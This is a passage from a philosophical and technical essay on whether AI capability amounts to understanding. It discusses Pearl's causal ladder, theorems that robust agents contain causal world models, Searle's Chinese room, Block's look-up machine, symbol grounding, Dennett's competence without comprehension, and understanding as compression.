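Someone who sees *X* on should expect *Y* to be on with probability 0.4/0.5 = 0.8, whether *X* causes *Y* or *Y* causes *X*. But to predict what happens when we switch *X* on ourselves, which Pearl writes as do(*X* = 1), we have to know which causes which. If *X* causes *Y*, the probability of any combination is P(*X*) × P(*Y* | *X*). Switching *X* on ourselves replaces whatever normally determines it, so we delete P(*X*) and keep P(*Y* | *X*), which gives a probability of 0.8 that *Y* is on. If *Y* causes *X*, the probability of any combination is P(*Y*) × P(*X* | *Y*). We delete P(*X*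 | *Y*), because *Y* no longer controls *X*, and the probability that *Y* is on stays at 0.5.

A third possibility is that a hidden timer controls both lamps, and each follows it about 88.7% of the time. The lamps would again agree in 80% of cases, but switching one would not affect the other.

| Structure | *Y* on, given that we see *X* on | *Y* on, if we switch *X* on | *X* on, if we switch *Y* on |
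|---|---|---|---|
| *X* causes *Y* | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.5 |
| *Y* causes *X* | 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.8 |
| A hidden timer controls both | 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

Watching the lamps a million times gives a more precise value for the first column but no information about the other two. A short experiment is far more useful. If we switch *X* on 20 times and *Y* comes on 16 times, this result is about 47 times as probable if *X* causes *Y* as under either of the other structures.

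Experiments don't answer every question on the top rung. Suppose we now know that *X* causes *Y*, and on one occasion both lamps were on. Would *Y* have been on if *X* had been off? The wire might reverse the signal 20% of the time. Since the lamps agreed on this occasion, it was not reversing the signal, and *Y* would certainly have been off. Or *Y* might copy *X* 60% of the time, be stuck on 20% of the time and be stuck off the other 20%. Then the probability that *Y* was stuck on, and would have been on anyway, is 0.2/0.8 = 0.25. Both mechanisms give the same results in every experiment in which we switch *X* on or off and watch *Y*. A doctor faces the same problem when asking whether a drug saved a particular patient or whether that patient would have recovered without it.

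### Three ways to learn about causes

Observation can sometimes show which variable causes which if the learner makes further assumptions. With more than two variables, for instance, the pattern of which ones vary independently may rule out some causal structures. This inference again relies on a bias, such as the assumption that the independence is not a coincidence.

For language models, a more important reply is that text also contains reports of experiments, such as "we switched *X* on twenty times, and *Y* came on sixteen times". Pearl's argument about passive observation therefore does not show that a model trained on text is limited to the lowest rung. This reply leaves open whether a model can work out the effects of an intervention that nobody has described. Language models have scored very well on tests of causal reasoning, but as Richens and Everitt note, researchers dispute whether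 the models are really reasoning causally. A model might only be repeating causal statements from its training text.

AI agents can also experiment, because they act and then observe the results. An agent that deletes a line of code and reruns the program is intervening in Pearl's sense. But an action is a clean experiment only if whatever prompted it does not also affect the outcome. If a doctor gives a drug mainly to the sickest patients, those who take it may die more often than those who don't, even if the drug does not harm them.

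### What capable agents must have learned

Richens and Everitt asked what an agent must have learned if it copes well with changes in its environment, rather than how it could learn about causes. Their agent makes a single decision and receives a score that depends on the decision and the environment. Someone may intervene on any of the environment's variables, and tells the agent what the intervention was. The agent's *regret* is how far its average score falls short of the best possible.

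"Robust Agents Learn Causal World Models" proves that if an agent's regret is always zero, its decisions are enough to reconstruct the causal structure of all the variables that affect its score, along with the probabilities. If its regret is small, the reconstruction is approximately right, though it may miss weak causal links.

The lamps show roughly how the proof works. Suppose an agent can't see either lamp and scores a point for guessing correctly whether *Y* is on. We tell it that we will switch *X* on with probability *q*, and otherwise switch *Y* off. If *p* is the probability that *Y* is on after we switch *X* on, *Y* will be on with probability *q* × *p*. The best guess changes from "off" to "on" when this probability passes one half. If *X* causes *Y*, so that *p* is 0.8, the change comes at *q* = 0.625. If *Y* causes *X*, *p* is 0.5, and "on" is never the better guess. By varying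 *q* and watching for the change, we can calculate *p* from the agent's guesses alone.

The theorem applies only if the agent does well under a very wide range of interventions, the best decision depends on the environment, and the decision does not change the variables that affect the score. It also has exceptions for finely balanced environments, though these are vanishingly rare in a mathematical sense. According to *What Must Generalist Agents Remember?* (2026), Ceriscioli and Mohan extended the result in 2025 to sequences of decisions that do affect the environment.

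Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, proved a similar theorem about agents that pursue many goals in one environment. The environment has finitely many states, the agent can see which state it is in, and it can get from any state to any other. The chances that an action leads from one state to another never change. The agent must be able to achieve goals made up of as many as *n* steps in sequence, and its chance of success must be at least 1 − δ times the best possible. Its choices then determine an estimate of the probability *P* that a given action in a given state has a given result, and the error of this estimate is at most

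√( 2*P*(1 − *P*) / ((*n* − 1)(1 − δ)) )

Suppose a lever opens a door with probability 0.7. We ask the agent to pull it 100 times and to choose in advance between two targets: the door opens at most *k* times, or it opens more than *k* times. A competent agent will switch targets when *k* is about 70, so we can infer the probability from its choices. If δ is 0.1, the formula limits the error to about 0.07 for an agent that can manage goals of 101 steps, and to about 0.02 for one that can manage 1,001. Agents that can manage longer goals must therefore have more accurate models.

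An agent that cares only about the next step is an exception, because it can choose the best action every time without its choices revealing any of the probabilities. The researchers also tried their method on agents that broke the theorem's assumptions, in a simulated environment with 20 states and 5 actions. Although each agent failed completely at some goals, the method still recovered a fairly accurate model as long as the agent did well on average.

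Later work weakens the assumptions. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) shows that an agent can't avoid learning about its environment by choosing at random, and that competence at a much smaller set of goals is enough. *What Capable Agents Must Know* (Nayebi, 2026) assumes only that the agent performs well on average. It also proves that an agent that can't see the whole situation must remember whatever distinguishes cases that call for different bets.

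### What the theorems leave open

Richens and Everitt conclude that no agent can control a system robustly without "understanding" it, in the sense of having learned a causal model of it. This supports the claim that increasing capability leads to understanding, but only when the capability is robust control. High scores on ordinary benchmarks don't show that a system would cope with interventions on every relevant variable.

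The theorems also don't show that training will produce such an agent. Richens and Everitt point out that no agent can learn to adapt to all the changes if its training data leave the causal structure undetermined, as passive observation of the lamps does. The theorems therefore support Pearl here, since they imply that an agent can't be robust in this way unless its data or biases settle which causal structure is right.

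The theorems also reveal little about what happens inside an agent. They establish that an agent's choices contain enough information to reconstruct a model, whatever the agent's design. An enormous table listing the best action for every situation and goal would satisfy the theorems just as well as an agent that reasons would. Richens and colleagues accept that their result does not show whether an agent uses its model to plan, or what the agent knows. Someone who thinks understanding requires an inner model that the system uses will need other evidence from experiments on its internal states.

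The models also do not reach the top level of Pearl's ladder, which concerns counterfactuals. Nayebi proves that even perfect knowledge of each action's effects does not generally determine what would have happened if the agent had acted differently. An agent that can reach every goal in one environment also may not have learned which of two simultaneous variables causes the other. Richens and colleagues observe that adapting to changes in the environment requires more causal knowledge than pursuing new goals in an unchanged one.

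Goodman and Deutsch could add that the theorems take the list of variables as given, although much of the difficult work lies in finding those variables. A new explanation often introduces something that was not on anyone's list. Einstein's explanation of gravity, for example, introduced the curvature of spacetime. The 2025 theorem also assumes that the probabilities stay the same over time, which rules out any grue-like change. Engineers can reasonably assume this about most machines, but the assumption would have failed for Swedish traffic in 1967, when the country switched from driving on the left to driving on the right.

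## The case that no amount of capability is understanding

A table of best actions could satisfy the theorems about capable agents, but few people would say that it understands anything. Some philosophers conclude from examples like this that understanding differs in kind from performance. They argue that for any AI system, present or future, we can describe another that does exactly the same things and understands nothing. If so, no set of abilities, however large, amounts to understanding.

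If this argument is right, capability does not constitute understanding, but it may still be evidence of understanding or lead to it. The American philosopher John Searle went further and argued that no system could come to understand just by running a program, however capable it became.

### Searle's Chinese room

*Minds, Brains, and Programs* (Searle, 1980) responds to work at Yale by Roger Schank and his colleagues, whose program answered questions about stories. In one story, a man orders a hamburger, it arrives burnt, and he storms out without paying. Readers infer that he didn't eat it. Schank's program could draw similar inferences because it contained information about what usually happens in restaurants. Some researchers held that such a program literally understands the story, a view Searle called strong AI. He had no objection to weak AI, the view that computers are useful tools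 for studying the mind.

Searle, who knows no Chinese, imagines being locked in a room with batches of Chinese writing and English rules that tell him which symbols to hand back in response to which others. He recognises the symbols only by their shapes. Unknown to him, one batch is a story, another contains questions about it, and the symbols he hands back are answers. Eventually his answers are as good as a native speaker's, and to people outside they look as good as the answers he gives to questions about English stories. But he understands the English stories and none of the Chinese.

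Searle later set out the argument as three premises and a conclusion:

- Programs are purely formal. They specify what to do with symbols according to their shape, or *syntax*.
- Minds have contents. Thoughts are about things, so they have *semantics*.
- Syntax alone is not sufficient for semantics.
- Therefore, running a program is not sufficient for having a mind.

The room supports the third premise. Searle accepts that a machine could think, since he regards the brain as a machine that does, and he allows that Martians with a different chemistry might think too. But he believes that understanding depends on the causal powers of the brain, as lactation depends on a particular biochemistry, and that no program has these powers just by being a program. He understands German partially, but he says a computer's understanding "is zero", so a better program would not bring it any closer to ours.

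### The systems, robot and brain-simulator replies

According to the *systems reply*, the man is only one part of a larger system that includes the rules, the scratch paper and the stored symbols, and this whole system understands Chinese. Searle answers that the man could memorise everything and do the work in his head. The whole system would then be inside him, and he still wouldn't understand Chinese. Someone might object that the man now contains a subsystem that does understand Chinese, but Searle replies that it is nothing like the subsystem that understands English. The English one includes the knowledge that "hamburger" refers to hamburgers, while the Chinese one includes only the knowledge of which squiggle comes after which. He adds that a stomach can also be described as processing information, and nobody thinks it understands anything.

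This answer has a gap. Searle argues that because the system is part of the man, and the man doesn't understand Chinese, the system doesn't either. But a part can have properties that the whole lacks. A man's heart may weigh 300 grams, though he doesn't. Searle needs a further reason to think that if anything in the man understood Chinese, the man would too. His opponents also need a further argument, since they can't cite the system's good answers as proof that it understands when the dispute is about whether good answers are enough.

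The *robot reply* puts the computer inside a robot with a camera, arms and legs. Searle first notes that this concedes that understanding is not only a matter of manipulating symbols. He then imagines himself inside the robot, where some of the Chinese symbols he receives come from the camera and some of those he hands back move the arms. He doesn't know this, and he understands no more than before. His answer again addresses what the man inside understands, whereas the reply was about the robot.

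In the *brain-simulator reply*, the program reproduces every neuron firing in the brain of a Chinese speaker. Searle replaces the computer with a man who opens and closes valves in a network of water pipes, with one connection for each synapse. He says neither the man nor the pipes understand Chinese, because the simulation copies only the formal pattern of the firings. Similarly, a simulated rainstorm doesn't make anything wet. But a simulated adding machine produces real sums, so the force of the comparison depends on whether understanding is more like rain or more like addition. Searle would reject the addition example too, because he says that when a computer prints "4", the symbol means four only to the people who use it.

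Searle accepts that behaviour is evidence of a mind. If a robot behaved like us over a wide enough range of situations, he would find it "rational and indeed irresistible" to think it had a mind, until he learned that a formal program explained its behaviour. His critics would still think it had a mind after learning this, because they do not accept that a program rules out understanding.

*Artificial Intelligence Is Stupid and Causal Reasoning Will Not Fix It* (Bishop, 2021) takes a similar position on neural networks and claims that computation "cannot understand anything at all". But when Bishop describes the genuine understanding that AI has failed to achieve, he mentions a capability, the seamless use of knowledge from one domain in another. If understanding consisted in this capability, gaining more of it would be progress towards understanding.

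### Whether it matters how the room works

Kim argued in *Understanding Is Not a Scalar* (2026) that the Chinese room persuades us because we picture a man looking up isolated symbols in rules that somebody else wrote. In his rulebook, "mountain" and "river" have no connection beyond what the rules state, and he can't tell whether a question is about geography or emotions. Some thought experiments don't depend on such details. The choice between letting a trolley kill five people and diverting it to kill one is just as hard if we replace the trolley with a driverless car.

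Searle's picture of a computer following written rules was a fair description of AI in 1980, but nobody writes the rules of a modern network, and words with related meanings usually have related representations inside it. Kim claims only that the old picture no longer gives us a reason to deny that today's models understand, not that they do understand or that Searle's conclusion is false.

The picture is still partly accurate, since a language model's weights usually stay fixed while people use it, like a printed rulebook. Searle also said that the room could run any formal program, and a network's calculations are a program, so the rulebook could contain the weights and the man could do the arithmetic. If a model had 100 billion weights, each used once per token, and he did one multiplication a second, he would need nearly 3,200 years to produce one token. It is hard to have a reliable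 intuition about what such a room would understand. This difficulty supports Kim's claim about why the original story persuades people, but it does not refute the premise that syntax is insufficient for semantics.

### Block's look-up machine

In *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981), the philosopher Ned Block described a machine simple enough that its inner workings are no mystery. Its programmers list every conversation that two people could type in an hour in which the second person's remarks all make sense. To choose those remarks, they might imagine how Block's Aunt Bertha would answer. When someone types a sentence, the machine finds the conversations that begin with it, picks one at random and prints the next line. After the person replies, it searches for conversations that begin with all three lines, and it repeats the process for each new reply.

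The machine would respond sensibly to anything, but Block says it "has the intelligence of a toaster". If it makes a pun, one of the programmers thought of that pun. Block compares the machine to a man who plays two chess grandmasters at once by copying each one's moves against the other. The man's moves are brilliant, but we can learn nothing about his own ability from them. Block concludes that whether behaviour is intelligent depends partly on what produces it.

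Nobody could build such a table. A 100-word conversation drawn from a vocabulary of 10,000 words has 10,000¹⁰⁰, or 10⁴⁰⁰, possible strings. Choi (2026), in *A Quantitative Definition of Intelligence*, compares this with the roughly 10⁸⁰ atoms in the observable universe. Even if each atom could store a whole conversation, the table would need 10³²⁰ such universes. Most of these strings are nonsense, but an hour-long conversation allows a vast number of sensible ones. Block considers an estimate of 10¹⁵ meaningful 20-word sentences. If an hour's conversation contains 100 of them, there are 10¹⁵⁰⁰ possible strings.

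Block replies that his machine only has to be logically possible. If understanding is just the capability to respond sensibly, then a machine with that capability but no understanding is logically impossible, like a four-sided triangle, and not just too large to build. We can describe the machine without contradiction, so the definition fails. This reply works against a claim about what understanding is, but it gives us little reason to doubt that an existing system understands.

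The computer scientist Scott Aaronson explains why in *Why Philosophers Should Care About Computational Complexity* (2011). A conversation of limited length can go only finitely many ways, so a table could in principle cover them all. But the table's size grows exponentially with the length of the conversation. With a vocabulary of 10,000 words, each additional word multiplies the number of possible strings by 10,000. A model with a trillion weights of 16 bits each stores only 1.6 × 10¹³ bits, so it has to use the same stored information in many different conversations. *Representation in large language models* (2025) points out that how language models do this is a more basic question than whether a look-up table could be intelligent.

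One could therefore redefine intelligence as the capability to respond sensibly without exponential growth in the resources required. Block answers that this gives up the original view, because it sets a condition on how the machine works inside. He also imagines a computer that predicts your replies by calculating the path of every particle in your body. It might avoid exponential growth, because it would use the same equations over and over. Block thinks it would not be intelligent either. This example is less convincing than the table, because the simulation would reproduce every step of your thinking in some form, and Searle and his critics were already arguing about whether that is enough for understanding.

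Hanoch Ben-Yami disagrees with Block for a different reason. In *Behaviorism and psychologism*, he argues that the machine's linguistic behaviour, not its inner workings, shows that it lacks intelligence. One might point out, for example, that the machine knows nothing about events after its programmers finished. Block replies that an intelligent castaway wouldn't know about recent events either. The castaway could learn the news from the conversation and then discuss it, but the machine could appear to do the same, since its list covers every sentence that anyone could type.

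Choi uses the difference between real systems and the table to define memorising and knowing. A system *memorises* if its description must grow with the number of answers it can give, and it *knows* a domain if its description stays the same size while the number of answers grows without limit. Someone could ask the man in Searle's room, in Chinese, to multiply any two numbers. No finite table can list all the products, so his rulebook must contain a method of multiplication. Choi concludes that syntax is sufficient for meaning wherever we can specify which answers are correct.

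The first part of this argument is right about unlimited arithmetic, though a person can name only finitely many numbers in an hour's conversation. But the conclusion assumes what Searle denies. A short multiplication program "knows" multiplication by Choi's definition. Searle already accepted that machines calculate correctly, but denied that the numerals mean anything to them.

### Words and what they refer to

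The man in the room has no way to connect Chinese words with the things they are about. In 1990, the cognitive scientist Stevan Harnad called this the *symbol grounding problem*. Suppose you had to learn Chinese from a dictionary written entirely in Chinese. If you already spoke another language, you might be able to decipher it, as scholars have deciphered ancient scripts. But if Chinese were your first language, each definition would only lead you to other meaningless strings. Harnad proposed connecting some basic words to things we can recognise with our senses, and using those words to define the rest. If you can recognise horses and stripes, and you learn that a zebra is a horse with stripes, you will know one when you see it.

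Emily Bender and Alexander Koller applied a similar argument to language models in 2020. In their thought experiment, two English speakers stranded on separate islands send each other messages through an undersea cable. A very intelligent octopus that has never seen either island listens in and learns which messages tend to follow which. It then cuts the cable and takes over one side of the conversation. It handles small talk well, and when the remaining islander sends instructions for a coconut catapult, it can answer "Cool idea, great job!" When a bear attacks and the islander asks how to fight it off with some sticks, the octopus can't help because it doesn't know what bears or sticks are. Bender and Koller define meaning as the relation between the form of a message and what the speaker intends to communicate, and they argue that a system can't learn this relation from form alone.

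Language models now give reasonable advice about bears. Unlike the octopus, which had heard only two people, they train on a huge amount of text in which people describe bears. The octopus story therefore seems wrong about what a system can learn to do from form alone, but that doesn't settle whether the system knows what a bear is.

Text also seems to carry more information about meaning than one might expect. In *The unreasonable effectiveness of pattern matching*, Lupyan and Agüera y Arcas (2026) replaced most or all of the content words in passages with nonsense. A model turned "He dwushed a ghanc zawk" into "He dragged a spare chair". The nonsense sentence alone could just as well mean "He painted a wooden fence", so a model has to use other clues. But the model's answer is also text, and a defender of the octopus argument will ask what connects the word "chair" to chairs.

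One answer, which follows Sellars and Brandom, is that a word gets its meaning largely from its place in reasoning. This is plausible for "prime number" or "grandmother", and text contains many inferences involving such words. It is harder to apply to "left" and "right". We can read that most people write with the right hand and that the heart is slightly to the left, but everything we read would still fit together if the two words swapped meanings. We need somebody to show us which is which. Sellars and Brandom also thought that mastering a language includes responding to what we perceive and acting on what we say, so their accounts still require grounding.

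The community of speakers may supply part of the connection. The Harvard Gazette's *Does AI understand?* (2025) recalls philosopher Hilary Putnam's example of an ant that happens to trace a line in the sand resembling Winston Churchill. Most people would say the ant has not drawn Churchill, since it knows nothing about him. A language model's sentences about Churchill are no such accident, because they depend on text by people who knew about him. Putnam also admitted he couldn't tell an elm from a beech, but when he said "elm" he still meant elms, because other speakers could tell. Emma Borg, whom Kim cites, argues that a model's words can get their meaning through this kind of deference. However, words can have meaning without the speaker understanding them, as when a child repeats "E = mc²" and says something true about energy.

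Adding pictures, sound and action is a more direct remedy. Many current models train on images as well as text, and some control robots. This at least partly meets Harnad's demand, and Bender and Koller's claim covers only systems that learn from form alone. But the philosopher Cheryl Chen says in the Harvard Gazette that genuine understanding also requires being "embedded in the world", the way a person who says "It's raining" has felt rain on her skin.

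Searle would say that adding a camera doesn't give a computer understanding, because the image reaches it as more symbols. His objection differs in this from the grounding objection, which the right inputs could meet. But our eyes also convert light into nerve impulses that look nothing like the objects we see, so turning the world into a code can't in itself prevent understanding. Searle has to say that the brain does something further with the impulses that no computation could do, and he leaves it to future research to find out what that is.

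Rapaport (2026), in *Has AI Succeeded?*, thinks that what intelligence "really is" matters less than whether we take a system to be intelligent. Alan Turing predicted in 1950 that people would eventually speak of machines thinking without expecting to be contradicted. Word meanings do change this way, as "computer" once meant a person who did calculations. People already consult language models as they would a human expert, whatever their philosophical views, though Rapaport calls the models' answers untrustworthy. He distinguishes credulous judges, who have a friendly conversation with a model and accept it as intelligent, from experts who probe it for what is missing. But the experts need some idea of what intelligence involves before they can look for gaps, so the question of what it really is still matters.

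Rapaport's earlier work on "syntactic semantics", from 1988, answers Searle more directly. Suppose a system contains both the word "bear" and a representation of bears that it formed through its senses. The link between the two is then a relation inside the system, which a program can handle. Critics reply that this does not connect the representation to real bears. Rapaport can say that people also know bears only through their representations of them.

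### The first step fallacy

Even someone who rejects Searle's argument can doubt that present methods lead to understanding. The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus adopted the term "first step fallacy" from the logician Yehoshua Bar-Hillel for the mistake of treating early success as evidence that the same method will reach the goal. For example, climbing a hill brings a person closer to the sky, but more climbing will not get him there.

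SHRDLU, a program that Terry Winograd wrote around 1970, could follow instructions about simulated coloured blocks and answer questions such as which colour the biggest cylinder was. The Universe of Discourse (2026), a blog, quotes the philosopher John Haugeland, who said that SHRDLU's world resembled a playroom "as a paper plane approximates a duck". Haugeland imagined offering to trade the program a squirt gun for a big red block and finding that the word "trade" was not in its vocabulary. He thought that adding more words would not solve the problem, because the designers had removed everything from the blocks world that could require real understanding.

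Seymour Papert, an AI researcher at MIT, had already replied to Dreyfus's papers of the 1960s, which claimed that early success in AI had given way to stagnation. In *The Artificial Intelligence of Hubert L. Dreyfus*, Papert (1968) asked how Dreyfus was measuring progress. He pointed out that the pioneers of aviation built and flew whole aeroplanes, while later engineers worked on technical problems that an outsider might not recognise as progress. Papert also accused Dreyfus of treating the failure of one method as the failure of all possible methods, and of drawing conclusions about all computers from the tiny ones of the time, when a machine with a million times the capacity might do better. He objected that Dreyfus asked whether computers could play chess, when the useful question was how well. A program beat Dreyfus at chess while one of his papers was in press.

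The history of computer chess partly supports both men. In 1958, Herbert Simon and Allen Newell predicted that a computer would be world champion within ten years. It took until 1997, when IBM's Deep Blue beat Garry Kasparov. Simon and Newell were right that a computer would win, though wrong about when, and Papert was right that greater capacity would matter. But Deep Blue understood stories no better than earlier machines did, so progress in chess turned out to be poor evidence of progress towards general intelligence.

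We can often extrapolate a trend safely if we know what is driving it and what might stop it. A skydiver's speed increases by nearly 10 metres per second during the first second of a fall. At that rate, she would be falling at almost 300 metres per second after half a minute, but she levels off at around 55 because air resistance grows with speed until it balances her weight. This would be hard to predict from a few measurements in the first second without knowing about air resistance.

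Extrapolating from rising scores to understanding also requires a reason to connect the two. Dreyfus's argument shows only that success so far doesn't establish the connection, not that there is none. Papert's reply has a similar limit, since an obstacle to one method may disappear with another, but we can't assume that it will. Language models easily handle Haugeland's offer of a trade, the particular obstacle on which SHRDLU failed. The more varied the situations a system handles, the harder it is to say that its designers have left out everything difficult.

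### Whether understanding needs experience

Some philosophers think machines lack understanding because they lack conscious experience. Galen Strawson asks us to imagine a Frenchman and an Englishman listening to the news in French, which only the Frenchman understands. They hear the same sounds, but Strawson says their experiences differ because only the Frenchman has the experience of understanding. He has also argued that nothing can really be *about* anything without consciousness. If so, a machine that experiences nothing can't understand French, however well it translates.

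Ludwig Wittgenstein thought that understanding was not an experience. He imagined a pupil who watches someone write 1, 5, 11, 19, 29 and suddenly says, "Now I can go on!" Perhaps the formula *n*² + *n* − 1 occurred to him, or perhaps he just felt that it was easy. But the formula could occur to someone who had no idea how to use it, and the feeling could be mistaken. Wittgenstein thought that the circumstances, such as the pupil's training in algebra and what he can go on to do, make it right to say that he understands.

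Wittgenstein could accept that Strawson's two listeners have different experiences and still say that the Frenchman's experience results from his understanding French. The Chinese room doesn't help Strawson much either. The man inside is fully conscious and still doesn't understand Chinese, so consciousness in general is not enough. Strawson would have to say that the man lacks the particular experience of grasping what the Chinese sentences mean.

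Kim treats experience as one dimension of understanding, separate from how well a system captures the structure of the world and how well it can report on its own states, so a system could rank high on one and low on another. Someone who agrees with Strawson will reject this division, because on his view a system without experience has no understanding at all. If he is right, no test of capability would settle whether a machine understands unless we could also tell whether it was conscious.

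## The case that enough capability brings understanding

Many philosophers and AI researchers reject Searle's claim that computers understand nothing and that a better program wouldn't change this. Some hold that understanding consists of abilities, so a system that gains enough of the right ones comes to understand. Others argue that a network trained to predict very varied material will do best if it captures whatever produced that material. A third argument is that a system's broad success may be hard to explain unless it understands. Someone can accept one of these arguments and reject the rest.

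### Dennett on competence and comprehension

The philosopher Daniel Dennett thought that Darwin and Turing had made the same kind of discovery. In 1868 a critic protested that, if Darwin was right, a perfect and beautiful machine could come about without anyone knowing how to make it. In *Darwin's "Strange Inversion of Reasoning"* (2009), Dennett accepts this as a description of natural selection and finds a parallel in Turing's work. The people who did calculations before electronic machines all knew what arithmetic was, and many had mathematics degrees. Turing showed in 1936 that a machine could do the same sums perfectly without this knowledge, by reacting to symbols according to fixed rules.

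Dennett calls the ability to do something without understanding it "competence without comprehension", and it is common in nature. A newly hatched cuckoo pushes the other eggs out of the nest and so gets more food, but it doesn't know that this is the reason for its behaviour. The larva of the caddis fly builds a food sieve that closely resembles a lobster trap, but it can't explain the design as people who make lobster traps can.

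Dennett argues that our own comprehension also arises from parts that comprehend nothing. Living cells consist of proteins that are not alive, and nobody thinks digestion or reproduction needs an extra ingredient. He asks why comprehension should be "the lone exception". In a talk for Big Think, he described comprehension as an effect of many competences, not an independent source of them. It also comes in degrees. A small child who says "Daddy is a doctor" understands something, though much less than an adult would. Dennett thinks that the more competent a machine becomes, the less convincing it is to insist that the machine comprehends nothing.

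Dennett's argument is a good answer to anyone who claims that a system can't understand because none of its parts does. But it doesn't show that every growing collection of competences leads to comprehension. A cuckoo with a thousand more fixed routines might still not understand why any of them worked, and Block's look-up machine would have an enormous competence with no layers of simpler competences beneath it. Dennett therefore needs to say which competences lead to comprehension.

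Dennett describes a ladder of four imaginary kinds of creature. Darwinian creatures are born with fixed behaviour. Skinnerian creatures try things out and repeat whatever brings a reward. Popperian creatures test an action in an inner model before they risk it, and Gregorian creatures also use thinking tools that others have made, especially words. In *Comment to Clatterbuck*, Dennett (2018) admits that he had said little about how evolution got from one rung to the next. He also agrees with the philosopher Hayley Clatterbuck that Darwin was too optimistic to think that Humean association, suitably expanded, could lead all the way from fish to people. So his view does not imply that more of the same kind of learning is enough for understanding.

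The difficulty is that competence can grow through tricks as well as through better models. A rat that falls ill once after eating an unfamiliar food may avoid that food from then on, as if it had updated an inner model of what is safe to eat. Dennett says that experimenters can easily fool the rat because it relies on the smell, and he calls the mechanism a cheap substitute for a more comprehending model.

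Dennett's account of language gives more support to the idea that machines could come to understand. He rejects the assumption that people must understand words before they can use them. Children use words first, notice later that they are using them, and gradually adjust their meanings to match those of other speakers. If he is right, the fact that a language model produces sentences before it understands any does not rule out understanding later. But he also recommended assuming that an animal lacks human-level comprehension unless nothing simpler explains its behaviour. In *From Bacteria to Bach and Back* (2017), he warned that people would overestimate how much their new thinking tools comprehend and hand over authority to them too soon.

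### Understanding as compression

Dennett's ladder does not explain why a network that learns to predict text would form an inner model. One answer is that a good model stores a great many facts in very little space.

In *Understanding as Compression* (2019), Wilkenfeld describes a fellow student who memorised a long proof in logic so that he could write it down quickly in an exam. Forgetting even one trivial line would have left him stuck. An experienced logician remembers only the rules of the system and the general plan of the proof, and works out the rest when she needs it. Wilkenfeld thinks understanding is this kind of compression, so one person understands a subject better than another to the extent that she can generate more useful information about it from a shorter accurate representation. By this standard, EQUATION, the program that calculates falling distances from a formula,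 does much better than LOOK-UP, which stores a table of them.

He measures compression by *minimum description length*. The best hypothesis minimises its own length plus the length of the data when described with its help. Suppose a sequence of 1,000 zeros and ones alternates except in ten places. Writing it out takes 1,000 bits. If stating the rule "alternate, starting with 0" takes 50 bits, and locating each exception takes 10, the total is only 150. If the exceptions fall at places 100, 200, 300 and so on, a further rule might cover all of them in 20 bits, which reduces the total to 70. Finding patterns in the exceptions can therefore help a learner reach the shortest description.

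Training on text rewards something similar. If a model gives the next token a probability *p*, a suitable code can store that token in about −log₂ *p* bits. A token with probability ½ takes 1 bit, and one with probability 1/1,024 takes 10. Lowering the average loss therefore means shortening the code for the text. The model also has limited storage. Suppose developers train a model with a trillion weights of 16 bits each on 15 trillion tokens from a vocabulary of 100,000. Without compression, each token takes about 17 bits, so the text would fill the weights nearly 16 times over. Such a model may memorise some passages, but it can't store everything word for word.

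Ilya Sutskever, then OpenAI's chief scientist, said in a March 2023 interview with Dwarkesh Patel that predicting the next token well means understanding the reality that led to it. He argued that people's thoughts, feelings and ideas lead them to write what they do, and that a model could deduce all of these from the text. Geoffrey Hinton, who shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Physics for his work on neural networks, likewise says that training a model to predict the next word forces it to understand what people are saying. As one example, he cites asking GPT-4 why a compost heap is like an atom bomb. The model answered that both involve a chain reaction, on very different scales of time and energy. Hinton thinks networks have to find such analogies because storing what two things have in common saves space.

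The reasoning has several gaps. In *Is the Scaling Hypothesis Falsifiable?*, Rushing and Gomez-Lavin (2024) point out that "simple" has a technical meaning in the theory of learning, and that researchers then assume the simplest model must be a simulation of the process that produced the data. The number of weights is also a poor guide to simplicity. The formula sin(*ωx*) has just one adjustable number, *ω*, yet it can separate any number of suitably placed points into any two groups.

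A short description can also be false. The Apperception Engine searched explicitly for short theories and sometimes settled on a false one. Wilkenfeld denies that every kind of compression adds to understanding. Someone who remembered a rule for a run of similar symbols in a proof, and memorized the rest, would save space without understanding the proof much better. He handles such cases by limiting his account to the kinds of compression that people find useful. He also presents understanding as a state of persons, so it is others who have applied his definition to AI. *Compressing Graphs* (2023) also links understanding to compression, but adds that what someone understands must have a connected structure, a condition that a file-compression program would presumably fail.

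The argument also depends on how much training rewards deeper understanding. Sutskever has used the example of a detective novel whose last page names the murderer. A model that followed the plot could predict the name. But suppose the novel has ten equally likely suspects and 100,000 tokens, and the model's average loss is 3 bits per token. Solving the crime would reduce the total loss by about 3.3 bits out of 300,000, or roughly 0.001%. Better grammar would reduce it far more. A defender can answer that whatever lets a model solve the crime also helps it predict what the characters say and do throughout the book, and that once a model has mastered grammar, further reductions must come from other abilities. The argument is therefore stronger as a claim about a nearly perfect predictor than about any particular model.

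People write the texts that a model learns to predict. To predict an astrology column, the model needs to capture what astrologers believe, whether or not those beliefs are true. Sutskever's argument therefore gives more direct support to the claim that models understand people than to the claim that they understand the things people write about, though the two kinds of understanding overlap where writers are mostly right.

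### Broad success and its best explanation

Hinton also defends language models by pointing to what they can do rather than how they learn. In 2023 Noam Chomsky and two co-authors dismissed them in a *New York Times* essay, which Hinton sums up as calling them a cheap statistical trick. Hinton replies that a cheap trick would not explain how they can answer any question. *Integrating Philosophy of Understanding With the Cognitive Sciences* (2022) similarly asks on what basis we can keep denying that deep networks understand, since they form hidden representations, generate new variables and can learn almost any task researchers set them.

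Arguments of this kind are common in science. In 1975 Hilary Putnam defended the view that scientific theories are at least roughly true by saying that their success would otherwise be a miracle. The strength of such an argument depends on the alternatives. A student who correctly answers 20 questions with four options each almost certainly wasn't guessing, since guessing would succeed only about once in a trillion attempts, but she may have seen the answers beforehand.

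New questions help to rule out memorisation. Suppose a student who understands the subject gets 90% of new questions right, while one who has only memorised old answers has to guess and gets 25%. Ten correct answers in a row are then about 366,000 times as probable if the student understands. A third student might use shortcuts that give the right answer 85% of the time. Ten correct answers in a row are only about 1.8 times as probable from the student who understands as from this one. Broad success is therefore strong evidence against luck and memorisation, but it is evidence against shortcuts only if the questions include cases where the shortcuts fail.

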